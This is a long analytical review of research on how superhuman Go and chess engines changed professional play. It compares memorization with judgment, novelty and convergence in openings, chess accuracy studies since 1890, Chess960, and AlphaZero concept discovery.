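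A better reply to the essay is that KataGo evaluates the whole board. If a player recites a joseki that is fine in isolation but builds strength facing the wrong way, the player's win rate and score both drop. Professionals' scores rose in whole-board positions that were new, so the players must at least have avoided bad choices among the patterns they knew. Opening choices differ enough in quality for this to matter, since professionals used to lose about two and a half win-rate points on an average opening move. They could have removed some of those losses just by dropping joseki that engines rate poorly on any board, but they would have needed some judgment to remove losses that depend on the rest of the board. The published averages combine both kinds of improvement.

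### Pattern memory between copying and understanding

Memory of local patterns falls between copying and understanding. It takes more skill than copying a recorded opening, since the player has to recognize the pattern in a new setting and decide whether to use it there, but it falls short of reconstructing the engine's evaluation. A player who knows that a certain exchange in the corner is good, but not which nearby stone makes it good, will keep playing it when that stone is missing.

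Nordic Go Dojo's *How should we learn from the AI?* advises students on moving from memorizing engine moves to judging positions. It recommends learning which kinds of whole-board position call for a similar local sequence, instead of learning one sequence for one position. According to the article, this is difficult because the engine provides only moves and a "good" or "bad" evaluation. The author first reviews a game without the engine, predicts where the turning points and mistakes were, sketches the expected win-rate graph, and only then checks the engine's analysis. Predicting first can show players where their judgment was wrong, which merely clicking through the engine's suggestions does not.

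Professionals relied on patterns long before engines, so the sceptical conclusion is less damning than it sounds. A reader commenting on *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, points out that when a master won games with a new opening, others adopted it, mostly without understanding it. If the professionals of 2015 were also playing largely from pattern memory, engines may have raised their scores by giving them better patterns, without much changing how they think about the opening or how much they depend on memory.

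### Whether variations teach more than game records

Players might learn different things from an engine's games than from the variations it displays. In their 2021 paper, Shin and colleagues describe a player as revising, after each game, both a way of evaluating positions and a strategy for choosing moves. Professionals who studied AlphaGo's published games could only guess why it had played a move and what it would have played next. With Leela Zero, they could look up its evaluation of any position and its predicted continuation, and the researchers attribute the players' improvement to this access.

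A persistent player can use the displays to find the reason for a move. Suppose the engine recommends a move that seems to fail to an obvious reply, and its expected continuation doesn't include that reply. The player can enter the reply and watch the engine refute it. If the refutation no longer works after the player removes a particular stone, the recommendation depends on that stone, and the player can look for one like it in other games. A game record doesn't allow this, since it contains only the replies the players chose.

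The timing also fits a simpler account, in which professionals with an engine at home saw far more good moves than before and absorbed the patterns without looking for reasons. Conscious reasons could even hinder learning if the old explanations for moves were simplifications that engines do not use. Both accounts could be true, because a player who explores many variations to find a reason also sees many positions. To distinguish their effects, a researcher would have to show two groups the same number of engine moves, let only one group explore the variations, and test both on new positions.

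Under either account, a professional can find an engine's move obvious in hindsight and still not think of it in the next game. Another comment under *how go players disempower themselves to ai* compares reviewing with an engine to checking a mathematical proof, which is much easier than constructing one. The commenter argues that the problem is worse with an engine because it gives the answer without the proof.

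### Evidence that would separate memory from judgment

In the same post, the sceptical essayist writes that evidence would be convincing if it showed that players understand the engine moves they copy well enough to stay at a higher level after the opening. The table covers this and other kinds of evidence, with the improvement expected under each explanation.

| Where to look for improvement | Reciting engine openings | Pattern memory | Better judgment |
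|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 21 to 50 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Replies when an opponent leaves the engine's line | No | Yes | Yes |
| Choice between two known joseki when a distant stone changes which is better | No | Little | Yes |
| Fights in the middle game | No | Little | Yes |
| Games from unfamiliar starting positions | No | Little | Yes |

The three tests in the 2023 study fall in or near the first two rows, where pattern memory and judgment lead to the same result. The South Korean records are the most useful evidence so far on the middle game, and the lack of improvement there favours pattern memory. Shin and colleagues suggest that players may have found these positions too complex and too varied across games to learn from. If so, professionals learned from engines mainly where positions recur. A researcher could check this by grading the same moves in points on the board and comparing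 only equally close games.

Games from unfamiliar starting positions would better separate memorization from judgment. An organizer could place a few stones in unusual spots before the game and choose a komi that makes the position even. Professionals who had learned only joseki would lose most of their advantage. No comparable games exist from before 2016, though, so researchers would have to compare players who train heavily with engines to players who don't, and those groups also differ in age and ambition.

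A third approach could use the existing records. Shin and colleagues call a move novel when the sequence on the whole board is new. They could instead look for moves where the surrounding stones, say in a nine-by-nine area, form an arrangement found neither in earlier human games nor in a large collection of engine games. If professionals' moves had improved as much in these positions as in familiar surroundings, memory of local patterns could not explain the improvement.

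## Whether Go play became more original or more alike

After 2016, professional Go games took fewer moves to diverge from past recorded games, while professionals increasingly played the same corner sequences as one another. Both trends can be real because, if all professionals adopt the same new opening, their games become more original relative to earlier games and more like other games from the same year.

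### How soon a game leaves the record

Shin and colleagues measured originality with a Novelty Index. A game's novel move is the first to depart from every earlier recorded game, and the index is 60 minus that move's number, so games that depart earlier score higher. If the first nine moves of a game had occurred together before but the first ten had not, the novel move is move 10 and the index is 50.

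The index tends to fall on its own, because each year's new games have more predecessors to follow. The yearly estimates, adjusted for lasting differences between players, fell as the record grew but rose sharply once superhuman engines appeared. A second measure of novelty, in the paper's appendix, also rose.

Reporters used a simpler figure, the share of games with a combination of moves never seen before. TechPlugged's *AlphaGo Spurs Creativity in Human Go Players, Study Shows* gives 63% for 2015 and 88% for 2018. Knotwilg, in *AI makes humans better*, a forum thread that opens with a translated newspaper article, gives 62% for 2016 and 88% for 2018. These percentages must depend on an early cut-off, since 99% of openings in the collection were new by move 21, but neither source gives it.

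### What a novel move costs

Shin and colleagues' regression also shows whether novel moves were good. The table gives the results as differences in the Decision Quality Index from an ordinary move played before superhuman engines.

| | Before engines | After engines | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move | 0 | +0.598 | +0.598 |
| Novel move | −0.608 | +0.505 | +1.113 |
| Novel compared with ordinary | −0.608 | −0.093 | |

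Before engines, the average novel move scored about 0.61 points below the average ordinary one, as one would expect if competition had already weeded out many bad moves from the familiar lines. After engines arrived, the gap was only 0.09 points, though novel moves were still slightly worse on average.

In the same forum thread, an amateur player, jeromie, suggests why new ideas became easier to test. Before engines, players could test an idea only by playing it, and a later mistake could lose the game even if the idea was good. An engine evaluates the idea separately from the game's result, so players can try many new moves in private and play only the sound ones in tournaments.

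Copying may also explain part of the gain, because the regression does not separate novel moves that match KataGo's first choice from moves that players invented themselves.

Novel moves themselves contribute almost nothing to the average improvement, although the title of Shin and colleagues' paper says that superhuman AI can improve human decisions "by increasing novelty". The novel move's extra gain of 0.515 points, spread over the 60 graded moves of a game, comes to less than 0.01 points per move, while the overall improvement is about 0.6. Novelty could still have helped indirectly, for instance by leading to positions that the players had studied and their opponents had not. The researchers leave open whether engines improved play through novelty.

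### How games can become newer and more alike

An example with invented numbers shows how the Novelty Index can rise while variety disappears. Suppose professionals use ten openings equally often. Each opening fixes the first eight moves and has appeared in 3,125 earlier games. From move 9 on, each turn offers five equally popular moves. A new game matches about 625 of the earlier games with the same opening through move 9, 125 through move 10, and one through move 13. Move 14 is typically the first at which it differs from every earlier game.

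Now suppose everyone switches to a single new opening, also eight moves long, which only 25 earlier games have followed. A new game matches five of them through move 9 and one through move 10, then differs from every earlier game at move 11.

| | Ten old openings | One new opening |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier games with the same first eight moves | 3,125 | 25 |
| Typical novel move | 14 | 11 |
| Novelty Index | 46 | 49 |
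| Chance that two games this year share an opening | 10% | 100% |

Although every player has made the same choice, the index rises by three points because few earlier games used the new opening. It returns to 46 once 3,125 games have followed that opening.

Shin and colleagues ran two checks on whether memorized engine moves could explain the rise in novelty. In one, they kept only the novel moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, and the index still rose, so players were not just copying that choice when they left the record. But this check cannot detect the kind of convergence in the example. If the engine prefers one of the five choices at move 11, the other four differ from its preference, and games that continue with them still leave the record early.

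In the other, more relevant check, the researchers generated 600,000 moves from games between engines, added them to the record as if they had been played just before superhuman engines appeared, and identified the novel moves again. That is about 10,000 games if each contributed 60 moves. Human games that repeated an engine's opening should now depart from recorded games later and score lower for novelty, but the trend hardly changed.

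In the invented example, 3,100 added engine games could remove the whole rise in novelty only if they used the new opening and then branched out as widely as the human games do. An engine that plays itself may repeat the same few continuations. If all 3,100 games followed a single line after move 8, a human game would match them at move 9 only one time in five, so most human games would still look novel. Professionals also used several engines and analyzed positions from their own games, so 10,000 engine games can contain only a fraction of what they studied.

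The re-run is good evidence that professionals were not reproducing complete engine openings. It doesn't show that their play became more varied, because it still compares each game with past games. It also can't rule out TuesdayBornWhale's explanation that players were combining memorized joseki.

### What match rates measure

Press reports usually illustrate sameness with match rates, the share of a player's moves that are the engine's first choice. The most common example is Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, whose match rate is reportedly 37.5%, compared with an average of 28.5%. Griffin (2026), in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*, attributes both numbers to a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League, South Korea's professional Go league. They were probably first published in a report by the news agency Yonhap, which Griffin lists as a source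 and whose reference number suggests a date of 8 November 2022.

Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* names the same study and credits MIT Technology Review, where Michelle Kim wrote about professionals' training in 2026. It adds that Shin Jin-seo's match rate with KataGo's newer networks may differ. 羊城晚报 repeats the numbers without a source. None of these articles gives the engine's settings or the part of the game the study covered, so the two rates are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

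The match rate of about 40% in Shin and colleagues' 2023 paper seems to imply that the average professional of the past seventy years played more like an engine than today's number one does. This is probably because the paper covers only the first 60 moves, where matches should be more frequent because players have studied many of the positions. If the league counted whole games, the two averages are easy to reconcile. For example, a match rate of 40% over the first 60 moves of a 240-move game and 25% over the rest gives an average of about 29%.

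Most of the games used to calculate the 40% match rate are also older than superhuman engines. Professionals must have found many of the engine's choices without its help, since many moves are obvious to any strong player. The match rate therefore does not mean that players copied 40% of their moves.

Changes in the match rate over time are more informative. After 2016, professionals in the game collections described in *PGD* (2022) and *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) chose the engine's move markedly more often during the first 50 moves of a game. Both papers conclude that professionals began to imitate the engine, although better judgment would also raise the match rate. Shin Jin-seo matches the engine on nine more moves in every hundred than the average professional. This could also reflect either imitation or better judgment, since the best player in the world would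 be expected to find more of the engine's moves than his colleagues do.

How often players match an engine's moves is at best an indirect measure of how alike they are. Two professionals can both match the engine 40% of the time in games that have nothing in common, or play identical openings that the engine rates poorly. Researchers need to compare players with each other to measure similarity.

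### Corner sequences after 2017

The best-known new opening move is the early 3-3 invasion. When an opponent has a stone on the 4-4 point of a corner, the invader plays underneath it at the 3-3 point and takes the corner, while the opponent builds a wall facing the rest of the board. Players traditionally thought this exchange favored the opponent early in the game. AlphaGo played it, and Google DeepMind (2017) described it as the most prominent of the program's new opening moves. Professionals have also stopped playing some moves that used to be common sense, according to the South Korean commentator Park Jeong-sang, whom Griffin quotes.

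Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, measured these changes in professional games from 2003 to 2021. They recorded the first eight alternating moves in the corner where fighting began, and calculated how often players used each sequence every year. The five sequences most popular before February 2017, when the updated Leela came out, quickly fell out of use. Four of the five most popular afterwards had been rare. The most popular of these rose from practically 0% of the total before the release to 18.7% soon after it.

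The new set of joseki was much less varied than the old one. For about fifteen years, the four most common sequences had accounted for 8–13% of the total, but their share then rose to 37%. Ke Jie complained in 2021 that watching the same openings again and again was tiring.

Choi and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squared shares of all the sequences:

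HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The index is the chance that two sequences picked at random from the same year are identical. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, or from one in 200 to one in 20. This is the clearest evidence that professionals came to play more alike, because the index does not depend on what earlier players did or on which moves an engine prefers.

One very popular sequence may account for much of the tenfold increase. A sequence with an 18.7% share adds 0.187², or 0.035, to the index. If this sequence reached that share in the year the index was 0.05, it made up about 70% of the total. All other sequences would then have contributed 0.015, still three times the index's old level.

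The strongest players converged most. In 2021, the ten most common sequences made up 66.8% of the sequences started by players in the top tenth of the rankings, and 52.6% of those started by players in the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues compare these figures with 4.02% and 2.48% in 2003, but that comparison exaggerates the convergence. The four most common sequences at the time had a combined share of at least 8%, so the 2003 figures must refer to the sequences that later became popular. The low 2003 figures therefore show how thoroughly players replaced the old sequences. The evidence that top players concentrated more on a few sequences is the gap between the two groups in 2021.

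Choi and colleagues argue that top players use more engine sequences because they understand them better and know how to continue afterwards. Top players might also use more of them because they study with engines for longer, or because they have more to lose from a slightly inferior joseki against a strong opponent. Convergence is compatible with understanding, because if one sequence really is fairest to both sides, players who judge well should all arrive at it, just as players who copy do.

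The measure leaves out some variety because the researchers dropped corners where one player made two moves in a row after the opponent played elsewhere. Their final sample contains sequences from about three quarters of the games. If players now leave corners unfinished more often and in more varied ways, the measure would not capture this. The researchers repeated the analysis with ten moves instead of eight, but that version still excludes the interrupted sequences.

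### Convergence before superhuman engines

Go openings had become less diverse well before 2016. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analyzed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, focusing on Black's first move and White's reply. Allowing for the board's symmetry, there are 16,902 possible pairs of moves. Players used only 256 of them, and eight pairs account for 90% of the games.

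Beheim measured diversity as an effective number of openings, calculated from the share p of each opening:

D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

If players use ten openings equally often, D is 10. If one opening accounts for 91% of games and the other nine for 1% each, D is only about 1.6, because the rare openings add little variety. Beheim repeatedly drew 100 games at random from each period so that the large number of recent games would not distort the comparison.

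Diversity by this measure reached its highest level since the Second World War in the early 1980s. It then declined, with low points in 1996 and 2012, and rose moderately when superhuman engines arrived. Beheim also calculated how much the mix of openings changed from one year to the next. This rate of change jumped in 2018 and soon returned to its earlier level. The third to fifth moves show a similar pattern.

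Engines therefore can't have caused the long decline in the variety of first moves. Beheim connects it with a change in who played whom. Professionals once belonged to many small groups that seldom met, but later formed a few large communities. A successful opening could then reach everyone quickly and displace its rivals before players had developed them. This is only a plausible explanation, because many other things changed over the same decades. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review that discusses these results, rightly concludes that anyone who blames AI for convergence has to separate its effect from that of the networks through which players learn.

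Beheim and Choi's group studied different parts of the opening, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Beheim's two-move measure shows which corner points the players occupy first, while the eight-move corner sequences studied by Choi's group show how they continue. Some of Beheim's data also suggest fewer continuations. Games in which both players started on 4-4 points in neighbouring corners branched out in many more ways between 1992 and 2015 than in the preceding decades, but in fewer ways after 2016. Professionals now seem to begin games in slightly more ways than in 2012 but to continue them in fewer.

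Beheim also mapped openings by how many moves must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one game's first 50 moves into another's. After 2016, games spread out slightly around existing groups on the map but formed no new ones, whereas players in the 1920s and 1930s opened up several new regions. A professional from 2015 could thus find many details of today's openings strange but still recognize their general plan.

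Players followed authorities before they had engines. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, professionals increasingly chose one eighth move in a popular opening, and they won respectably often with it. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, called the move poor, and it soon vanished from professional play. Go Seigen could comment on only a limited number of positions, but an engine evaluates every position a professional enters. Players who once followed different teachers can also now consult the same program, which probably makes their play converge faster and more thoroughly.

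### Whether the middle game became more engine-like

Evidence from later in the game is harder to interpret. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled areas of a board depend on each other. They had KataGo forecast who would own each point, added a stone at a random empty point, and recorded how the forecast changed for every group and contested area. They repeated this many times and combined the links between areas whose forecasts changed together into one number, strategic tension, which is high when a single move can affect several fights at once.

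Professional games from 2016 to 2026 have more tension than games from 2000 to 2015, and are closer to Leela Zero's games. Professionals apparently leave more of the board unsettled now, as engines do. However, the increase started around 2008. The researchers point out that Go programs such as Crazy Stone were improving then, but those programs were far too weak to teach professionals much. Tension rose fastest between 2016 and 2019, so superhuman engines may have accelerated a change that was already under way.

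These are averages for whole eras, so they show that the typical game changed but not whether individual professionals became more alike. Professionals also did not copy engines in every way. In tournaments between different programs, engines play farther from the previous move, closer to the edge and less often in contact with enemy stones than humans do. Since 2016, professionals have shifted slightly away from the engines on all three measures.

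## What chess records show over a longer period

Elite chess players' moves have improved gradually since the mid-1990s, and researchers have found no further gain from the neural-network engines of the late 2010s. In Go, by contrast, professionals' openings improved within about two years of the first superhuman engine. Part of this difference arises because the Go studies mainly graded opening moves, while the chess studies mostly left them out.

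### Training against the first chess computers

Chess players could practise against machines long before machines could beat a master. The first commercial chess computer went on sale in the West in 1977. Soviet players had practically no access to one until 1989, because Soviet industry made no competitive model and a Western trade embargo blocked imports. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, treated this difference in access as a natural experiment. They followed about 20,000 tournament players from Western Europe and the Soviet Union through more than 500,000 games between 1970 and 2000.

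Their main measure was the Elo rating, which chess federations calculate from results. A player gains points by winning and loses points by losing, and surprising results move the rating further. The difference d between two players' ratings gives the share of points the first player can expect to score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Access to chess computers raised ratings by about 11 points, which increases a player's expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. Western players gained an advantage after 1977 and lost it after 1989, so a permanent difference between them and other players can't explain the result.

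The true effect may well be larger. The researchers knew only whether players lived where computers were on sale, not whether they used one. Ratings also don't capture any improvement that opponents share. In games between Western and Soviet players, which avoid this problem, access to computers raised the chance of winning by six percentage points.

Two further patterns suggest that the computers were responsible. Players improved only if they were weaker than the best computer on sale at the time, and they improved more in countries with few chess events, where human opponents were harder to find. Early computers always opened the same way when they played White, so their owners usually took White. Players' moves also improved more with White than with Black, which fits this habit, but the difference could be chance.

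Gaessler and Piezunka also examined what players don't learn from computers. People who train with a computer see fewer of the blunders that human opponents make when tired or distracted. They counted a move as a blunder if its loss was among the largest tenth. The table shows how a player's chance of winning changed, in percentage points, compared with a player who had no computer access and whose opponent did not blunder.

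| | No computer access | Computer access |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent does not blunder | 0 | +7.7 |
| Opponent blunders | +32.4 | +37.3 |

An opponent's blunder was worth 32.4 points to players without access to chess computers and 29.6 points to players with it. Gaessler and Piezunka conclude that players who trained with computers were worse at exploiting blunders. However, the 2.8-point difference is only just statistically significant, and it may also be because players with access already won more of the games without blunders, which left fewer games for a blunder to turn into a win. They also won more often than the other players when the opponent blundered. The study therefore suggests a gap in what players learn from machines, but it doesn't show that these players had lost a skill.

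Today's engines might widen that gap, because a superhuman opponent makes even fewer human mistakes than a 1980s computer did. But they might narrow it, because professionals now also use engines to analyze games between humans, and the engine shows the refutation of every blunder.

### Rating players by their moves

Researchers usually give a chess player's average loss per move in centipawns. If four moves lose 0, 10, 0 and 50 centipawns compared with the engine's best moves, the average loss is 15 centipawns, or 0.15 pawns.

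But the same loss matters more in some positions than in others. A player who drops two pawns' worth of advantage in an even game has probably lost it, while a player who is a queen ahead can do so and still win easily. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, found in more than 150,000 games that players lost more per move as the position became more one-sided. They therefore scaled each loss. When both evaluations, in pawns, favor the same side, the formula is:

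scaled loss = |ln(1 + evaluation after best move) − ln(1 + evaluation after move played)|

A drop of 0.20 pawns becomes a scaled loss of 0.18 when the evaluation falls from +0.20 to 0, and 0.05 when it falls from +3.00 to +2.80.

Regan and Haworth used these losses to rate players without looking at their results. The engine Rybka 3 evaluated up to 50 possible moves in each position. The researchers then fitted a statistical model of a fallible player with two parameters: sensitivity, the ability to tell slightly inferior moves from the best one, and consistency in avoiding bad moves. The fitted model predicts how much such a player would lose on average over a fixed set of positions. A formula based on players with known ratings turns this prediction into a rating:

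rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average scaled loss

*Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) gives an average scaled loss of 0.057 pawns per move for players rated 2700, who are among the world's best, and 0.088 for players rated 2200, the usual threshold for a master. The difference is only about 0.03 pawns per move, so a small change in the average can represent a large change in strength.

The next table shows the ratings that this method gives to groups of players with the same official Elo rating in three periods.

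| Official rating | 1976–1979 | 1991–1994 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 2609 | 2609 | 2589 |
| 2500 | 2547 | 2537 | 2528 |
| 2400 | 2406 | 2406 | 2435 |
| 2300 | 2257 | 2248 | 2304 |

A given official rating reflected about the same quality of play in the 1970s as it did thirty years later. Players from 2006 to 2009 could train with engines much like the one that graded them, which might have raised their scores at any given rating, but the table shows no consistent sign of this. The rise in ratings at the top therefore probably reflects better play. The highest rating was 2720 in 1985 and 2872 in 2013.

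Move quality also depends on the kind of game. In the world championship match that Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov began in 1984, Regan's method rates their play at 2588 in the first nine games and 3002 in games 10 to 29. They can't have improved by 400 points during the match. Nearly all the games in the second group were draws, and they were shorter, with about 41 graded moves per game compared with 65 in the first nine. Players make fewer mistakes in quiet positions. If modern professionals steer towards such positions more often, their average loss will fall even if their judgment stays the same.

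### Move quality since 1890

The longest chess record covers 1.6 million moves from more than 24,000 games played between 1890 and 2014, according to *Better than our predecessors*, a university announcement from LMU. In *Life cycle patterns of cognitive performance over the long run*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) compared these moves with the choices of the engine Stockfish 8. The players were 20 world champions and their opponents, 4,294 people in all. Move quality rose throughout the twentieth century, and rose faster during the 1990s, according to the paper as quoted in Nautilus' *Scientists Analyzed 24,000 Chess Matches to Understand Cognition* (2020).

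The researchers link the improvement more to when players were born than to when they played. Later generations of chess players seem to have reached a higher level, which would make sense if young players gained most from better ways of learning. In Go, by contrast, people who were already professionals improved after 2016.

In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) looked more closely at the period in which engines overtook humans. For each year from 1985 to 2021, they took the 20 highest-rated players, the 20 best players under 20 and the 20 best over 65. They used Stockfish 16 to grade moves 11 to 60 of these players' games played at normal time limits. They graded 11.6 million moves in total, including those of the opponents.

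The top 20 players performed at a constant level until the mid-1990s, improved until the early 2010s and then levelled off. The researchers also tested for abrupt changes and found no jump in the top players' accuracy, but they found one in the juniors' accuracy around 1999, when personal computers, strong engines and the internet were all spreading. The best engine available to the public reached the level of the top human players between 2002 and 2006, so the juniors' jump came slightly before engines became superhuman.

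The two studies disagree about the size of the gain. Between the mid-1990s and 2010, the share of moves that matched the engine's first choice rose by more than 8% in Strittmatter and colleagues' data, but by only about 2% among the top 20 players in the other study. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the samples. The first sample, world champions and their opponents, changes as one champion retires and another rises, and it includes opponents of very different strengths, so the top 20 are a better guide to the highest level of play.

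Bilalić and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.75 between the top players' accuracy and the strength of the best public engine. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two quantities that rise over the same 36 years will be correlated. Game databases, internet play and the number of rated players also grew in those years. Modern professionals play many more games than professionals did a century ago, according to a Medical Xpress (2020) report on Strittmatter's study. Coaching spread as well, but game records don't show which players had good coaches. The records can show when players improved, but not how much of the improvement came from engines rather than these other changes.

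The record for youngest grandmaster raises the same difficulty. Bobby Fischer earned the title, the highest in chess, at 15 years and 6 months in 1958, and his record stood until 1991. By 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months. It has since fallen by only three months, although engines have become far stronger. Easy access to games and opponents may have mattered more than engine strength, or there may be few children who could earn the title any younger.

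### After AlphaZero's games appeared

DeepMind published ten of AlphaZero's chess games in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later. In January 2019 the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan published *Game Changer*, a book with many more games and detailed analysis.

Sadler and Regan sorted AlphaZero's play into themes for chess players to study. One is the advance of the rook's pawn, the pawn at the edge of the board, towards the enemy king. A pawn that reaches the square diagonally in front of the castled king's shelter takes away an escape square and can tie down defenders for the rest of the game. Another is giving up material for lasting activity. Human players had always sacrificed pieces, but usually to win something back or to checkmate within a few moves. AlphaZero often gave up a pawn or more with no immediate return, to keep its own pieces active and the opponent's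 passive.

These explanations came from people who had studied the games. A player could test one by predicting in which positions the rook's pawn should stay on its starting square, then checking with an engine.

Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called AlphaZero his "hero" in 2019 and said he had become "a very different player in terms of style". From July 2018 to October 2020 he went 125 games without a loss, winning 42 and drawing 83. Commentators noticed that he sacrificed material for long-term activity more often.

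Bilalić and colleagues looked for an effect of these ideas on move quality and found none. The top 20 did not improve after 2017. Carlsen's accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was among his best, but below his level of 2012 and 2013. This suggests that he changed his style without making better moves on average, which would be possible if his old style was about as good by the engine's measure. His opponents may also have found the new positions harder to play, but his own accuracy would not show that.

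The researchers say chess players gained less than Go players because chess engines were already much stronger than any human when AlphaZero appeared. Go professionals, by contrast, went straight from weak practice programs to superhuman ones.

The accuracy of top players and juniors fell in 2020 and 2021. Bilalić and colleagues say that Leela Chess Zero, an open version of AlphaZero's method, became available then, but earlier in the same paper they date its arrival to 2018. They also suggest, more plausibly, that accuracy fell because shorter time limits became more common, leaving players less time to think, and because many played from home during the pandemic.

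Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether ideas spread, because a quiet move and a sacrifice receive the same score if the engine evaluates them equally. Researchers could measure AlphaZero's influence directly by counting advances of the rook's pawn and long-term sacrifices before and after December 2017, and checking whether players used them in the right positions. Experimenters have instead taught grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero.

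### Opening preparation moves the contest to memory

Every ordinary chess game starts from the same position, so players can analyze the first moves for months in advance. Grandmasters did this before engines existed, but their analysis often contained mistakes that an opponent could find during the game. With an engine, a player can check each plausible reply at home and memorize the answers, in some lines for twenty moves or more. An opponent who has not studied the line has to calculate with the clock running. If both players have studied it, they may reach a level position entirely from memory.

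A well-prepared player sometimes chooses a move that the engine ranks below its top move. Suppose an engine gives White +0.30 after one move and +0.10 after another, but the opponent has memorized the answers to the first and never looked at the second. The second can be the better choice because an opponent who has to think alone may easily lose more than the 20-centipawn difference over the next few moves. The evaluation doesn't take this into account because it is based on strong replies.

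Many professionals have responded to engine preparation by playing offbeat openings. In the second game of the 2023 world championship, Ding Liren pushed a rook's pawn one square on his fourth move, which hardly anyone had tried at that level, and lost. In the sixth game he won with the London System, which grandmasters once considered harmless. Two games are too few to show whether the approach works, but in both Ding gave up a small theoretical advantage to make his opponent think.

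Engines are one of several influences on which moves top players choose. In *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, which Bilalić and colleagues cite, Lappo and colleagues found that familiarity, reputation and personal success also affect these choices.

Preparation also complicates the accuracy studies. To measure thinking instead of recall, Regan and Haworth skipped the first eight moves, Bilalić and colleagues skipped the first ten, and Strittmatter and colleagues excluded "book" moves, well-known moves that players recall from memory. Their results therefore don't cover the opening, where Go professionals improved most. But prepared lines often continue past move ten, and the studies then count recalled moves as good decisions.

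A calculation with invented rates shows how much preparation could raise the match rate. Suppose a player finds the engine's first choice 55% of the time when thinking and 90% of the time when remembering, and that 30 moves per game count towards the average. If the player prepares two moves further than before, the match rate rises by 2 × 35 / 30, or 2.3 percentage points. That is about as large as the top 20's entire improvement between the mid-1990s and 2010, so better preparation could explain most or all of it. Testing this would require match rates for each move number. If preparation is the cause, the gain should be largest just after move ten and disappear later in the game.

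### Chess960 as a test of unprepared play

Bobby Fischer proposed a more drastic response to preparation in 1996. In Chess960, also called Freestyle chess, a draw decides how the pieces on each player's back row are arranged, with both sides receiving the same arrangement. The bishops must stand on squares of opposite colors and the king must stand between the rooks. This leaves four squares for each bishop, then six for the queen, then ten ways to place the two knights, and the king and rooks fill the last three squares in the only permitted order:

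4 × 4 × 6 × 10 = 960

In Chess960, players learn the starting position only shortly before the game, and nobody can memorize deep analysis of all 960 positions. Chess960 therefore comes close to a test that Go lacks, of how well professionals play from unfamiliar starting positions. Players who depend on memorized openings should do much worse in these games.

Results so far suggest that players who are strong in ordinary chess are also strong in freestyle chess. On the Freestyle Chess Grand Slam tour in 2025, Vincent Keymer won in Weissenhaus, Carlsen in Paris and Levon Aronian in Las Vegas. Carlsen was the world's top-rated player in ordinary chess, and the other two were established elite grandmasters. Carlsen co-founded the tour and has promoted the format because it makes players think from the first move.

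However, the order among the best players can change. In the final of the first official Chess960 world championship, in 2019, Wesley So beat Carlsen 13.5–2.5. Carlsen was then world champion in ordinary chess and the highest-rated player. The match had only a few games, played at fast time limits, so it is weak evidence that So had better judgment in unprepared positions.

The tour's organizers mostly invite players who are already at the top in ordinary chess, so the results can't show whether someone with a weak memory for openings but excellent judgment would do better. Elite players also need far more than opening knowledge to reach the top, since ordinary games continue long after preparation ends. It would therefore be surprising if their play collapsed when the pieces started on different squares.

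The quality of early moves would be more informative than game results. Researchers could use an engine to grade the first ten moves of Chess960 games and compare each player's average loss in evaluation with that player's loss in ordinary games, separately for the opening and for the moves after preparation ends. Players who rely heavily on memory should have a much higher average loss in the first ten moves of Chess960 than in the first ten of ordinary chess. The games would need similar time limits, and the comparison would have to account for difficulty, because some Chess960 starting positions pose immediate problems while others develop much like a normal game.

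Even this would not show whether engines have improved players' judgment over time. Fischer introduced Chess960 less than a year before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and elite players took it up seriously only later, so there is no large collection of Chess960 games from players who had never trained with a strong engine.

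## What experiments show about learning from engines

An experiment with four grandmasters suggests that top chess players can learn ideas from an engine's moves and use them in positions they have never seen. In a larger trial, club players learned less than half as much when they could ask an engine for the best move at any time. Experimenters choose the positions, decide who gets help and test players afterwards without it, so they avoid several problems that make game records hard to interpret. But most experiments were small or short, and only the one with grandmasters involved players of professional strength.

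### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

Sadler and Regan described AlphaZero's style by studying its games, so they could find only ideas that a strong player would recognize. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's neural network for concepts, which they define as units of knowledge that a person or program can learn and then use to solve a task.

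AlphaZero's network processes each position through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The nineteenth layer, one of two that the researchers searched for new concepts, produces 16,384 numbers for every position, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with 16,384 dimensions. Researchers have found that networks often represent a concept as a direction in such a space, so a position that lies farther in that direction contains more of the concept. The researchers calculate a position's score for the concept by multiplying each coordinate by the matching entry of the direction and adding up the products.

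To find directions that nobody had labelled, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search, which compares many continuations and prefers one. They assumed that there is a reason for the preference and that the reason appears in the network as a direction. The preferred line might increase something useful, such as the activity of the pieces. In that case the direction v must satisfy this condition at every step t of the line:

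v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

Here z⁺(t) is the layer's list of numbers after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) is the list after t moves of an inferior line. If the preferred line prevents something instead, the researchers reverse the inequality.

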